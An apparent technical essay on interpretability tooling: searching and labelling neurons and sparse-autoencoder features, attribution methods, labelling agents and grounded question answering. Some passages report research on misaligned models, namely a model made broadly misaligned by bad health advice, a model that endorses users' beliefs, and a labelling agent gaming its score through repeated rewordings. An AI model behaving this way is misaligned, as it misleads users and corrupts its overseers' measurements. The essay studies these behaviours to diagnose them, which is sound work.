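For "What does dimension 63 encode?", the system takes these steps:

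1. **Match the identifier.** The pattern `dimension[s]?\s*(\d+)` finds the word "dimension" followed by a number, and extracts 63.
2. **Classify the question.** It names one dimension, so the 20 results are split 12, 4, 2 and 2.
3. **Look up the unit.** The system fetches all four documents whose identifier field is 63, marks them as exact matches and multiplies their similarity scores by 1.5.
4. **Fill the remaining places.** Semantic search adds eight documents about other dimensions, including 67, 351 and 332, and eight from the other three indices.
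5. **Sort.** Exact matches come first, and within each group the documents are in order of similarity.
6. **Assemble the evidence.** The system groups the documents by dimension and passes them to the language model with the question.

Sorting by exact match first is more important than the boost. Suppose dimension 63's summary had a similarity of 0.45 to the question (an invented figure). The boost would raise it to 0.675, which is still below the 0.722 of the prepared question "What does dimension 64 encode?", so sorting by boosted similarity alone would put the wrong dimension first. When exact matches come first, the boost can't change the order, because it multiplies all their similarities by the same factor. It could help only by raising a document above the minimum similarity of 0.3, if the system applies that limit after the boost.

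The evidence for dimension 63 lists lipstick as its main attribute, with a correlation of 0.303. The template's phrase "primarily encodes" is strong wording for a correlation of that size. The evidence also includes a variance of 0.0174 and 368 strong correlations with other dimensions, 156 of them above 0.9. The redundancy notes list dimensions 320, 241 and 310 as near-duplicates. The prepared questions about dimensions 64 and 96 appear below this, along with a note on the 35-member lipstick family.

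Only four of the 20 documents are about dimension 63. The family note is useful context, but the questions about dimensions 64 and 96 match only in wording. When a question names one unit, it would be safer to return fewer documents, or to drop those about units that neither the question nor the matched record mentions.

If the user then asks a follow-up question such as "What about its correlation with dimension 501?", the system has to replace "its" with "dimension 63's" before matching. To do this, it keeps a list of the units under discussion. The list also helps with filters, whose numbers restart in each layer. The patterns match "filter 5 in conv1" but not "filter 5" alone, so the system has to get the layer from the conversation.

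### Why the search needs both identifiers and meaning

An embedding model learns from ordinary text, where "63" and "64" appear in similar contexts. That text doesn't indicate that dimensions with neighbouring numbers may be unrelated. Chouman and colleagues tried adding a distinctive code, such as DIM_063, to the start of each document, but this didn't make semantic search reliable.

Searching the documents for the number as a keyword can return the wrong dimension's documents. The number 320 appears in dimension 320's own documents but also in dimension 63's redundancy notes, so the lookup should use a separate identifier field instead of the text. The patterns that extract the number from a question also need care. One of them accepts any number with up to three digits when the question is about dimensions, so that it can handle lists such as "dimensions 49, 4, and 215". Without further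 checks, it could also match the 10 in "the top 10 dimensions for smiling" and retrieve documents for dimension 10.

Exact matching fails on questions about concepts because they contain no identifier to look up. "Which heads copy earlier tokens?" contains no head number, but the search returned two known induction heads, head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6, along with head 1 in layer 5. Keywords help only if the user and the record use the same word. Even then, a record that mentions "dog" may list it only as the filter's third-strongest class.

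For a fixed vocabulary, combining semantic search with an ordinary database query often works best. Semantic search can match "grinning" to the stored attribute "smiling", and the query can then sort all 512 dimensions by their strength for smiling. The query uses the stored numbers directly, so the ranking doesn't depend on how a template phrases them. Free-text descriptions have no column of numbers to sort by, so retrieval has to rely on semantic search alone.

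### Searching descriptions or a unit's own examples

Searching the records is only one way to find a unit, and the best way depends on what the user starts with.

| The user has | Route | What has to run for each search |
|---|---|---|
| A concept in words | Search the descriptions | A text embedding model |
| A phrase or picture, for an image network | Compare it with the images that activate each unit | An image-text model |
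| A text that shows the concept | Run the text and list the units it activates | The network under study |
| A behaviour of the model | Rank the units by their estimated effect on the output | The network, forwards and backwards |

Neuronpedia offers description search over its whole collection. One typical record, for a feature in the small model Pythia 70M, has the description "occurrences of the word 'search'". Neuronpedia also shows the record's explainer model, GPT-4o mini, and the features with the most similar directions. Description search is fast and is the natural choice when a user has only a concept. But it misses units that have no description or a wrong one. It can also miss units when the user asks about their effect and their description covers only what activates them.

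With SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues search the averaged embeddings of each neuron's own examples instead. They first crop the images to the part that matters to the neuron, so its vector is

v_k = (1/n) Σ F(x_i),

where F is the image-text model and x_1 to x_n are the crops. In their tests, about 30 images were enough for a stable average. The same model embeds the user's phrase as q, and the neuron's score is

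score(k) = cos(v_k, q) − cos(v_k, q₀).

Here q₀ is the embedding of an empty phrase, such as "an image of a close up of" with nothing after it. Subtracting it corrects for neurons whose images resemble almost any caption. Suppose neuron A has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog snout" and 0.25 to the empty phrase, while neuron B has 0.24 and 0.18 (invented figures). A ranks first before the correction, but B ranks first after it, with a score of 0.06 to A's 0.02.

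The correction also makes it easier to tell when no neuron matches a phrase, which a search that always returns its ten best results would hide. A score of zero or less means that the phrase fits a neuron no better than an empty phrase does. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford in the image classifier ResNet50v2.

Users can also search with pictures, or with broad terms that return concepts they didn't expect. A search for "person" in the same classifier returned a neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and an auditor could then check which classes rely on these neurons. Because the vectors don't depend on the network's architecture, users can search several networks at once with the same phrase.

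This method works poorly for polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its average lies between the two and may match neither phrase well. Abstract concepts are also difficult, because their example images may have little visible in common. The image-text model also has to suit the subject, so for a skin cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues switched to one trained on images of skin lesions. In some networks, a neuron's strongly negative values are meaningful too, so they gave each neuron two entries, one for its highest activations and one for its lowest.

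### Running a text and listing the active units

Users can search with an example text instead of describing the concept. Neuronpedia can run any text through a model and rank features by their highest activation. Its example is a sentence about the novel *Great Expectations*. If the user selects only the title and sorts by the sum of the activations on those words, the top result becomes a feature for the word "Great". This kind of search can easily match wording instead of meaning.

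*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a newer version that lists the top features for each token, sorted by default by the number of tokens they activate on. Users can hide features that are active on too much text. They can also hide the token that marks the start of a text, where activations can be large enough to obscure all the others.

The limit on how often a feature can be active is a matter of judgement. Lin had to raise it to find a feature for words that begin with "z", because such a feature is active more often than one for "zebra". The feature Lin found was active on all 427 words starting with "z" in a Scrabble list, but Lin tested no other words, so the result doesn't show that the feature is inactive on them.

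Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used prompts as their main way to search up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The five features most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for

- the Golden Gate Bridge
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
- "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
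- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

All five fit the prompt, but one prompt isn't enough to tell which of them a user wants. Templeton and colleagues often used sets of prompts instead. They kept features that were active on every prompt about the concept and removed those that were also active on unrelated prompts. The removal step helped most with images, because some features respond strongly to almost any picture. To find features for the Golden Gate Bridge, they removed those also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, such as prompts about AIs that pretend to be good.

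Strict filters can discard the right feature if it is inactive on just one prompt. With more examples, one can instead train a classifier, which combines evidence from all of them. Templeton and colleagues trained a simple classifier on feature activations to tell secure code from vulnerable code, and used it to find a feature for security vulnerabilities.

Labels made all of these searches easier because the researchers could quickly see what each active feature might represent. A description store is therefore useful even when the search itself uses activations. The researchers also looked at the features whose directions were most similar to that of a feature they had already found.

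### Ranking units by their effect on the output

The most active units are often not the ones that most affect the answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", the model has to connect Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers and the Lakers to California. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

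Removing each active feature to measure its effect requires a separate run per feature. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a tiny change in each activation. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest measured effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the result also depends on the alternative answer used for comparison. With some alternatives, the top features were merely related to trivia questions or geography.

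Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use this method to search about two million features in OpenAI's models. They start with a completion C that shows an unwanted behaviour. Its loss, L, is lower the more likely the model is to produce it. For a feature with direction d, they ask how much L would rise if the activation a along d were replaced by its average, ā. The estimate at one token of the prompt is

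δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where g is the gradient of L with respect to the activation. For example, if g · d is −0.2 and the activation along d is 3 above its average, δ is 0.6. The positive value means that the feature made the completion more likely.

Many features make any fluent answer more likely. To remove them, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion, C′, which follows the same prompt but lacks the unwanted behaviour. If the same feature has a g · d of −0.15 for C′, its δ is 0.45, and only the difference of 0.15 counts towards the behaviour. They average this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of completions, then rank the features.

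They tested the ranking on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, behaving badly on other subjects too. Using 35 pairs of completions, they selected the 100 features with the highest attribution differences. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the results. More features from the attribution list than from the activation list could increase or reduce the misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second test, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

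One feature came first in both tests. GPT-5 described it, based on the texts that activate it most, as long political argument and emotionally charged commentary. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote provocative and aggressive text. This feature was the strongest one for steering a model towards misalignment, but a search for "bad health advice" among descriptions based on activating texts would probably have missed it.

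The attribution estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between a and ā, and it can be far off where the effect levels out. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore treat steering as a separate check. Attribution finds only features that are active on the chosen prompts, and it needs completions that the model produced. It also covers one layer at a time, so it can miss steps in earlier or later layers. Because it returns only numbers, users still need descriptions to interpret the results.

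### From hundreds of units to tens of millions

Chouman and colleagues' stores cover between 144 and 512 units each, which is few enough to compare each query with every document. The largest store, with 5,457 documents, needs about two million multiplications per query. For Neuronpedia's 50 million units, one embedding of the same size per unit would take up about 77 gigabytes and require 19 billion multiplications per query. Four documents per unit would quadruple both figures.

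Large stores often use approximate search. One common method sorts the embeddings into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters closest to the query. With 50 million embeddings in 10,000 clusters, searching the 50 closest would take about 260,000 comparisons, roughly 0.5% of the number an exhaustive search needs. The search misses any good match in the other clusters, but this loss is easy to measure by running an exhaustive search on a sample of queries and comparing the results. Lookups by identifier should use an ordinary database key instead, because it finds the right record every time.

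Filtering can make the approximation unnecessary. Most questions are about one model, and many are about one layer. An SAE for a single layer may have only 16,000 features, few enough to search exhaustively. Lin's per-token search works on one such set at a time, which keeps it manageable but prevents a user from comparing all layers in one search. The system should filter before ranking. If it first takes the best 100 results from the whole store and then keeps only those from layer 12, none may be left.

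Excluding dead features is another easy way to shrink the search. In the 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so excluding them would leave about 12 million to search. Their records should still be kept in case other texts activate them.

Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on nearby layers of the residual stream are highly similar, so a search for "dogs" across all layers could return much the same feature ten times. Comparing the features' directions, or their activations on the same texts, identifies these near-duplicates more reliably than comparing their descriptions, because the wording of descriptions varies. The results page can then show one feature from each group of near-duplicates, with the others listed below it.

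The duplicates should stay in the store, though. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra stripes and fish stripes are similar in meaning but may have different functions in a network that must tell the animals apart. Similar features in different layers can also respond differently to steering, so a user who wants to change the model's behaviour may need to try both.

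## Labelling a unit from retrieved descriptions

A search can also help label a unit that has no description yet. The system can pick the closest entry from a bank of ready-made labels, write several candidate labels and test them on the unit, or give a language model the stored descriptions of related units. Each method relies on different evidence and has different likely sources of error.

### Choosing the closest label from a bank

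Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label a neuron in an image network by comparing lists of numbers.

1. Run a collection of images through the network and record the neuron's average activation on each one.
2. Use CLIP to calculate how well each image matches each of 20,000 common English words. This gives one list of scores per word.
3. Choose the word whose list is most similar to the neuron's.

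Nobody has to label the images. The result depends heavily on how step 3 measures similarity. Cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The best measure builds on

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where B is the set of images that strongly activate the neuron and t is a word. The second term penalises words that match almost any image, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the version they use, an image can belong to B partly, depending on how strongly it activates the neuron. The method labelled all neurons in five layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 in four minutes.

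To label a neuron, Dreyer and colleagues reuse the SemanticLens search score, with each label on a prepared list as the query. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, this method uses only the images that activate the neuron most.

Oikarinen and Weng tested their labels on the last layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for one class and the class name is the correct label. They used a sentence-embedding model to measure how similar each chosen label was to the class name. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

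| Bank of labels | Average similarity to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| The class names themselves | 0.97 |

The last row is an easy test, but it shows that the method usually finds the right label when the bank contains it. Most of the error with 20,000 words therefore seems to come from the bank. The choice of images also matters, since similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.37 when the same 20,000 words were used with a different image collection, CIFAR-100. In a test on 500 random neurons, the label was a good match for 65.5% of them on average.

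A bank can be tailored to the network. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, asked GPT-3 which features help to recognise each class in an image, and used the answers as the bank. One unit got the label "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", and ablating it cut accuracy on the guacamole class by 84%. The example was hand-picked, but ablation is a much stronger check on a label than a similarity score. Such a bank is limited to the features the language model lists, so if the network has learned to recognise photographers' watermarks, the bank probably has no entry for them.

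### When no label fits

The closest label in a bank may still be wrong. The table below uses invented numbers for two neurons, one that responds to bicycle wheels and one that responds to watermarks. Each cell shows the neuron's similarity to the candidate label, followed by the score after subtracting 0.19, which is each neuron's similarity to an empty phrase.

| Candidate | Wheel neuron | Watermark neuron |
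|---|---|---|
| "bicycle wheel" | 0.29 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.01 |
| "round window" | 0.25 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.00 |
| "printed page" | 0.17 → −0.02 | 0.22 → 0.03 |

Suppose the system requires a score of at least 0.05. It then labels the wheel neuron "bicycle wheel" and leaves the watermark neuron unlabelled. Without the threshold, it would label the watermark neuron "printed page", and later searches for neurons related to books would return it. Leaving the neuron unlabelled is right here, because a researcher then knows to look at the images and perhaps add "watermark" to the bank.

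The similarity threshold for accepting a label has to come from data, because scores vary with the embedding model and the type of image. One way to set it is to take units with known labels, remove the right label from the bank and record the highest score among the wrong labels that remain. If wrong labels often reach 0.08, a threshold of 0.05 is too low.

In the example, "round window" also passes the threshold, so the neuron might respond to anything round. Testing it on new images could settle this, but raising the threshold wouldn't, because all the scores come from the same images.

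### Trying candidates on the unit

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which writes its own candidate labels and tests them. It first adds cropped versions of the images that activate a neuron most, so that small details count. An image-captioning model describes the most activating images in this enlarged set, and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises what the captions have in common as five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each label, and the system runs all 50 through the network.

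If the neuron responds to wheels in general, pictures of wheels should rank near the top of the 50 by activation, but if it responds to round shapes, the round windows should rank just as high. Generated pictures help separate things that usually occur together in the original collection, such as wheels and roads. The final score combines each candidate's ranking with how closely its pictures resemble the images that originally activated the neuron.

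Human raters chose Describe-and-Dissect's labels as the best explanation more than twice as often as those from the best earlier method. But Oikarinen and Weng point out that such ratings usually cover only a few of the images that activate a neuron most.

The ranking is also relative, so the best of five bad candidates still ranks first. A store would need an extra condition, for example that this candidate's pictures activate the neuron more than ordinary images do. The testing step works with candidates from any source, so a builder can skip the captioning and test the five closest labels from a bank.

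### Agents that revise their labels

For text, a simple improvement is to also show the explainer examples that do not activate the unit. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the explainer ten activating and ten non-activating documents and asks it to name a property that only the activating ones share. This can narrow a broad label but does not test it. Agents propose a label, test it on the unit and use the result to write a better one.

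*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses several language-model agents to label polysemantic neurons. One agent drafts broad descriptions, and another splits them into single conditions, such as "#" at the start of a Python comment. Clustering then merges duplicates. For each remaining meaning, another agent refines the description over up to five rounds, writing eight new versions in each and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. Adding these rounds raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.452 to 0.550 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. If the final score was computed on the same texts used to choose the versions, some of this gain comes from choosing, among up to 40 versions, one that scored well by chance.

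Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) present InterpAgent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For each candidate label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model and calculates seven scores. It uses the weakest scores to revise the label. For instance, a low detection score suggests that the label is too broad. If two different labels do about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

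One feature was originally labelled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised label added that the feature responds to informal French in such texts. A revised label ranked first for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Up to four revised labels competed with one original. If there were four and all five labels were equally good, a revised label would come first about 80% of the time. The win rates for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and the rate for GPT-4o mini is well below it. The French example shows that revision can correct a bad label, but the win rates don't show that it improves the typical label. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original, on new texts.

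Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that writes three labels for each feature, describing what activates it, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote words like "cute". The input and output labels differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable, which is another reason to store them separately.

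DAFI can also collect evidence for a single new feature without searching a large collection of text. It puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. After revision, labels that started from this evidence scored 88.5% on the input test, compared with 91.4% for labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples.

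The table compares the agents' results and costs. "One-pass" means that the explainer writes a label once and never revises it.

| Agent | Result | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| NeuronScope | Correlation 0.05–0.10 higher than without revision | Not given; up to 40 versions to score for each meaning |
| InterpAgent | A revised label ranked first for 64–83% of features | $0.006, against $0.0002 for one pass |
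| DAFI | Input score of 91.4%, against 78.3% for another agent; output score of 66.7%, against 27.8% for a one-pass method | 758,000 tokens |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Average score of 81.6%, against 83.8% for one pass | $0.39–$1.70 |

DAFI revises its labels using the same kinds of score shown in the table, which gives it an advantage over a method that makes only one attempt. Even so, a gain of 39 points on the output score is large.

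The last row is the strongest evidence against using agents routinely. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 one-pass labels by hand and found problems with 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven did not reflect that the feature was mainly about the output, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. They then built an agent to fix such problems, with tools for testing hypotheses and steering the model. The agent did no better than one-pass labelling on the 27 features with scores for every method.

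The scores may be part of the problem. Experts who investigated the same features by hand averaged only 67.6%. One expert wrote that a feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while the one-pass label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were more accurate but harder for the scorer model to apply. Their agent also learned to optimize for the score. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings in a row to gain 2%, without investigating further.

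At InterpAgent's price, labelling Neuronpedia's 50 million units would cost about $300,000, compared with $10,000 for one-pass labelling. Agents make more sense for units whose one-pass label fails a test, or for the few units that someone is about to rely on.

### Naming units from the descriptions of related ones

Stored descriptions can be the evidence for a label. Most work on this concerns attribution graphs, which show how the units active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer. A graph can contain hundreds of units, so researchers group those with similar roles and name each group. Doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

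In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5 mini groups features using their descriptions. It is first given the prompt, the studied model's three most likely next tokens and the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, and it sorts those features into named groups. It then assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. Features that don't fit any group stay ungrouped. The instructions require group names to come from the members' descriptions and not from the prompt, which reduces the risk of naming a group for what the prompt suggests should be there. Grouping costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40–80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

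Two tests compared the groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one, a language model was given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. In the other, it was given ten texts and had to pick the five that activated the group's features.

| Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
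| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favours GPT-5 mini for two reasons. First, it compares descriptions with other descriptions, and GPT-5 mini formed its groups from descriptions, whereas people can use other evidence. Second, the wrong options come from ungrouped features, which are mostly irrelevant and easy to rule out when GPT-5 mini has sorted the whole graph. On the text test, which uses real activations, the automatic groups are about as good as the human ones.

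A separate test used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas to answer "Austin". The method found a group for the unstated state or country on 97 prompts and missed it on two. The graph for the remaining prompt contained no features for the state or country. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, which is also causal evidence for the labels.

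It did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers in two parallel ways, one that calculates the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the result. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 group names referred to any arithmetic mechanism, and most named surface features such as particular digits. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test, so a group can be consistent and easy to recognise even when its name leaves out what its members do.

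The method's results also depend on the type of unit. On the capitals prompts, the method grouped 60.2% of features but only 21.6% of raw neurons, probably because many neurons have no clear description to group by.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons without using stored descriptions. For each neuron, it calculates how much each word in a prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons with similar contribution profiles, averages the profiles in each group and has a language model describe the averages. The description therefore reflects what the group did on those prompts, while a stored description reflects what a single neuron usually responds to.

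On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the language model's descriptions of inputs predicted the real values about as well as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779. Its descriptions of outputs did better than the expert's, with 0.812 against 0.648. However, the model had 20 attempts at each description, and only the best counted. In a full run on the Dallas prompt, ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

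All this work names groups of units. Few studies seem to have given a language model the labels of a new unit's neighbours and asked it to name that one unit. WeightLens comes close, since it takes some of its candidate words from connected features. DAFI reuses lessons from earlier features about how to investigate, such as which tests to run, rather than labels. These lessons raised from 58% to 92% the share of new features for which all three labels passed.

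Neighbours' labels could still help by supplying a technical term that the explainer would miss, or by keeping the wording consistent across the store. They could also lead to a more specific label if the language model has to state how the new unit differs from its neighbours. But similar units are not identical, and the neighbours' labels may be wrong.

### How errors spread between labels

Suppose four neighbours of the brown-fur filter labelled "dogs" have the same wrong label because of the same images. A researcher adds a new filter that also responds to brown fur, and a search returns these five as the most similar units. A language model reads the five "dogs" labels and gives the new filter the same label. The next similar filter will then have six neighbours with that label.

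The five labels agree because they repeat the same mistake. Suppose each label has a 30% chance of being wrong (an invented figure). If the errors were independent, all five would be wrong only 0.24% of the time, so agreement would be strong evidence. If all five errors have the same cause, the chance is still 30%, and the later labels add no evidence to the first.

Wrong labels in a real store are likely to share causes, because the same explainer model usually writes all the labels, using the same prompt and examples from the same collection. If its labels tend to leave out what units do to the output, as seven of the 50 labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked did, they will probably do so for a whole neighbourhood of similar units. Tests that compare descriptions with each other can't reveal this. None of these studies measured how often a wrong label spreads to other units.

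### Testing a borrowed label

The remedy is to treat a label borrowed from a unit's neighbours as a guess and test it on new activations of the unit itself. The test needs examples that separate the borrowed label from other explanations. For a hypothetical image filter, pictures of dogs without brown fur and of other animals with brown fur could help show whether the filter responds to dogs or to brown fur. Fresh examples from the same collection are not enough, because they can contain the same bias.

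| 20 pictures of each | Number that activate the filter |
|---|---|
| Brown dogs | 18 |
| White dogs | 2 |
| Brown bears | 17 |
| White cats | 1 |

"Dogs" is the wrong label, because only half of the dog pictures activate the filter and most of the bear pictures do. "Brown fur" fits much better: 35 of the 40 pictures with brown fur activate the filter, and only 3 of the 40 without it. If nine out of ten dogs in the original collection were brown, about 82% of the dog pictures in a fresh sample would activate the filter (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%), and "dogs" would look like a good label.

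The full procedure could be:

1. Have the explainer write a label from the unit's own examples before it sees any neighbours.
2. Retrieve the neighbours' labels and add them as further candidates.
3. Write or collect examples on which the candidates make different predictions.
4. Run them through the network and score each candidate.
5. Store the best one if it passes a fixed threshold, and otherwise store no label.

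The order of the first two steps matters because an explainer that has already read "dogs" five times may overlook the bears. If the label describes the unit's effect on the output, step 4 also has to include an intervention.

The record for each label should list the neighbours that contributed to it. When someone corrects a neighbour's description, the system can find every label that borrowed from it and test those labels again. The system should not use a borrowed label as evidence for labelling other units until that label has passed its own test.

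## Answering questions about a model's behaviour

A store of tested labels is enough to answer some questions about a network, but others require running the network again, sometimes thousands of times. A search returns records for either kind of question, and a language model can turn almost any records into a fluent answer, so the system has to work out which kind of question it has before it searches.

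### Four kinds of question

| Question | What can answer it | Is the store enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What does filter 81 do? | The filter's record | Yes, within the limits of the evidence behind the description |
| Which filters respond to dogs? | A search over all the records | Mostly, but it misses filters with no label or a wrong one |
| Why did the classifier call this cat a dog? | The filters active on this picture, then an intervention on them | No |
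| Does the classifier often mistake cats for dogs? | Its verdicts on many pictures | No |

The store lists filters 81, 39 and 122 as dog filters, and their records summarise how they responded to thousands of pictures other than the cat that the classifier called a dog. A language model could easily write that these three filters caused the mistake, even though all three may have barely activated on that picture. The mistake may have come from a filter labelled "horse" that reacts to grass.

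The system therefore has to run this picture through the network and list the filters that were active or, better, those with the highest attribution. Their descriptions suggest explanations. The system tests an explanation by ablating the filters it involves and checking whether the classification changes to cat. As a control, it should separately ablate the same number of other active filters, because ablating any large part of a small network can change its classification.

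A user who only wants to know which part of the picture mattered can edit the picture instead, which doesn't require stored descriptions. If removing the grass changes the model's output, the grass mattered, whichever filters carried the information.

Answering some questions about units also requires knowing causes that the records don't contain. One example query from Chouman and colleagues is why filters 0, 16 and 17 in the first layer are correlated. The records give filter 0's correlations with the other two, 0.75 and 0.74, but no reason for them. These filters all take the same image as input and don't feed into each other. They may be correlated because they detect similar patterns, or because they detect different patterns that tend to occur in the same images. Distinguishing between these explanations requires test images that contain one pattern without the other.

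Questions about general tendencies are the easiest to get wrong. A language model may have a feature for flattery simply because it was trained on a lot of flattering text, so finding that feature in the store doesn't show whether the model flatters users. Testing this requires sending the model many ordinary requests and counting how often it flatters. The store can help to choose the requests, and later to look for the units behind the behaviour.

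If the system can't run the network, it can still give a useful answer to the last two kinds of question by listing the units that might be involved and stating that nobody has tested them on this input.

### Tying the answer to the records

Once the system has the right records, it has to keep the language model from adding to them. In Chouman and colleagues' prompt, the evidence, grouped by unit, comes with four other parts:

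- a description of the network
- rules for using the evidence, such as citing specific data and keeping facts apart from interpretation
- explanations of terms, such as what a family of dimensions is
- a format for the answer, with numbers quoted exactly as stored

The rule about facts and interpretation is hard to follow when the records mix the two. Filter 0 in the classifier's first layer has an average activation of 0.154 on cars, 0.142 on frogs and 0.138 on trucks, compared with 0.128 overall, so even its response to cars is only 20% above its average. Yet its manipulation guide includes the advice "To enhance automobile/frog detection: amplify filter 0." The template generated this advice from the ranking of classes, not from a test of the filter. A language model that follows its instructions perfectly will still present the advice as fact, because the advice is in the evidence.

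The remedy is to mark each statement in the record as measured, inferred or tested. The answer to "What does filter 0 do?" could then have three parts:

- **Measured:** average activation of 0.154 on cars and 0.128 overall.
- **Interpretation:** the filter probably detects a simple pattern that is slightly more common in pictures of cars.
- **Not tested:** whether amplifying the filter makes the classifier more likely to choose "car".

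The language model can also write a placeholder that names a field, which the software then replaces with the stored number. This prevents the model from misquoting the number, though it can still name the wrong field.

Chouman and colleagues compared four prompts that presented the same evidence in different ways, and used the small model Qwen3-8B to write the answers. These are the results for the image classifier.

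| Prompt | Cited numbers that match the records | Claims supported by the evidence | Word overlap with a reference answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and question only | 100% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Evidence sorted under headings | 93.5% | 99.7% | 0.18 |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 95.9% | 51.6% | 0.26 |
| Full rules, terms and examples | 93.9% | 68.2% | 0.40 |

The prompt without any instructions did best on both measures of accuracy, so the table doesn't support their conclusion that explicit instructions to rely on the evidence make answers more reliable. For the face network, about 99% of numbers matched with every prompt. The full prompt did produce answers closer to the reference answers, probably because they explained more, but each explanation can also go beyond the evidence. A short prompt may be better for a simple lookup.

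### Why a model says 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Transluce's Monitor, released in October 2024, is an interface for asking why a language model gave a particular output. It uses the database of neuron descriptions from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which covers all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Users can see which neurons were involved in an answer, group them by the meaning of their descriptions, and change a whole group at once.

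In one of Transluce's examples, a user asks which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, and the model makes the well-known mistake of answering 9.11. The neurons Monitor found included groups whose descriptions mention the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. The model answered correctly when neurons of this kind were switched off.

The descriptions suggest how the mistake could arise. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that treats the numbers as dates or verses would put 9.11 after 9.8. The descriptions gave the user these associations instead of only a list of neuron numbers. The intervention was needed to test whether the associations affected the answer, because some might appear whenever a text contains "9" and "11".

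The explanation still depends on labels that may not fit this case. Choi and colleagues based each description on the texts that activate a neuron most, but they sometimes found that the neurons with high attribution were active at lower levels, which the descriptions might not cover. A neuron whose strongest examples are Bible verses could respond to something broader at moderate levels, such as any two numbers with a mark between them. Puri and colleagues found that many of these descriptions have low purity, which makes this more likely.

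These neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so Choi and colleagues described the two directions separately. One neuron has its highest values on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland. A system that retrieved the description for the wrong direction would report nearly the opposite of what the neuron was responding to.

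One corrected answer is also weak evidence, because switching off neurons can change an answer for many reasons. Software versions are a third possible explanation for the error, since version 9.11 comes after version 9.8. Testing other pairs of numbers can help separate the explanations.

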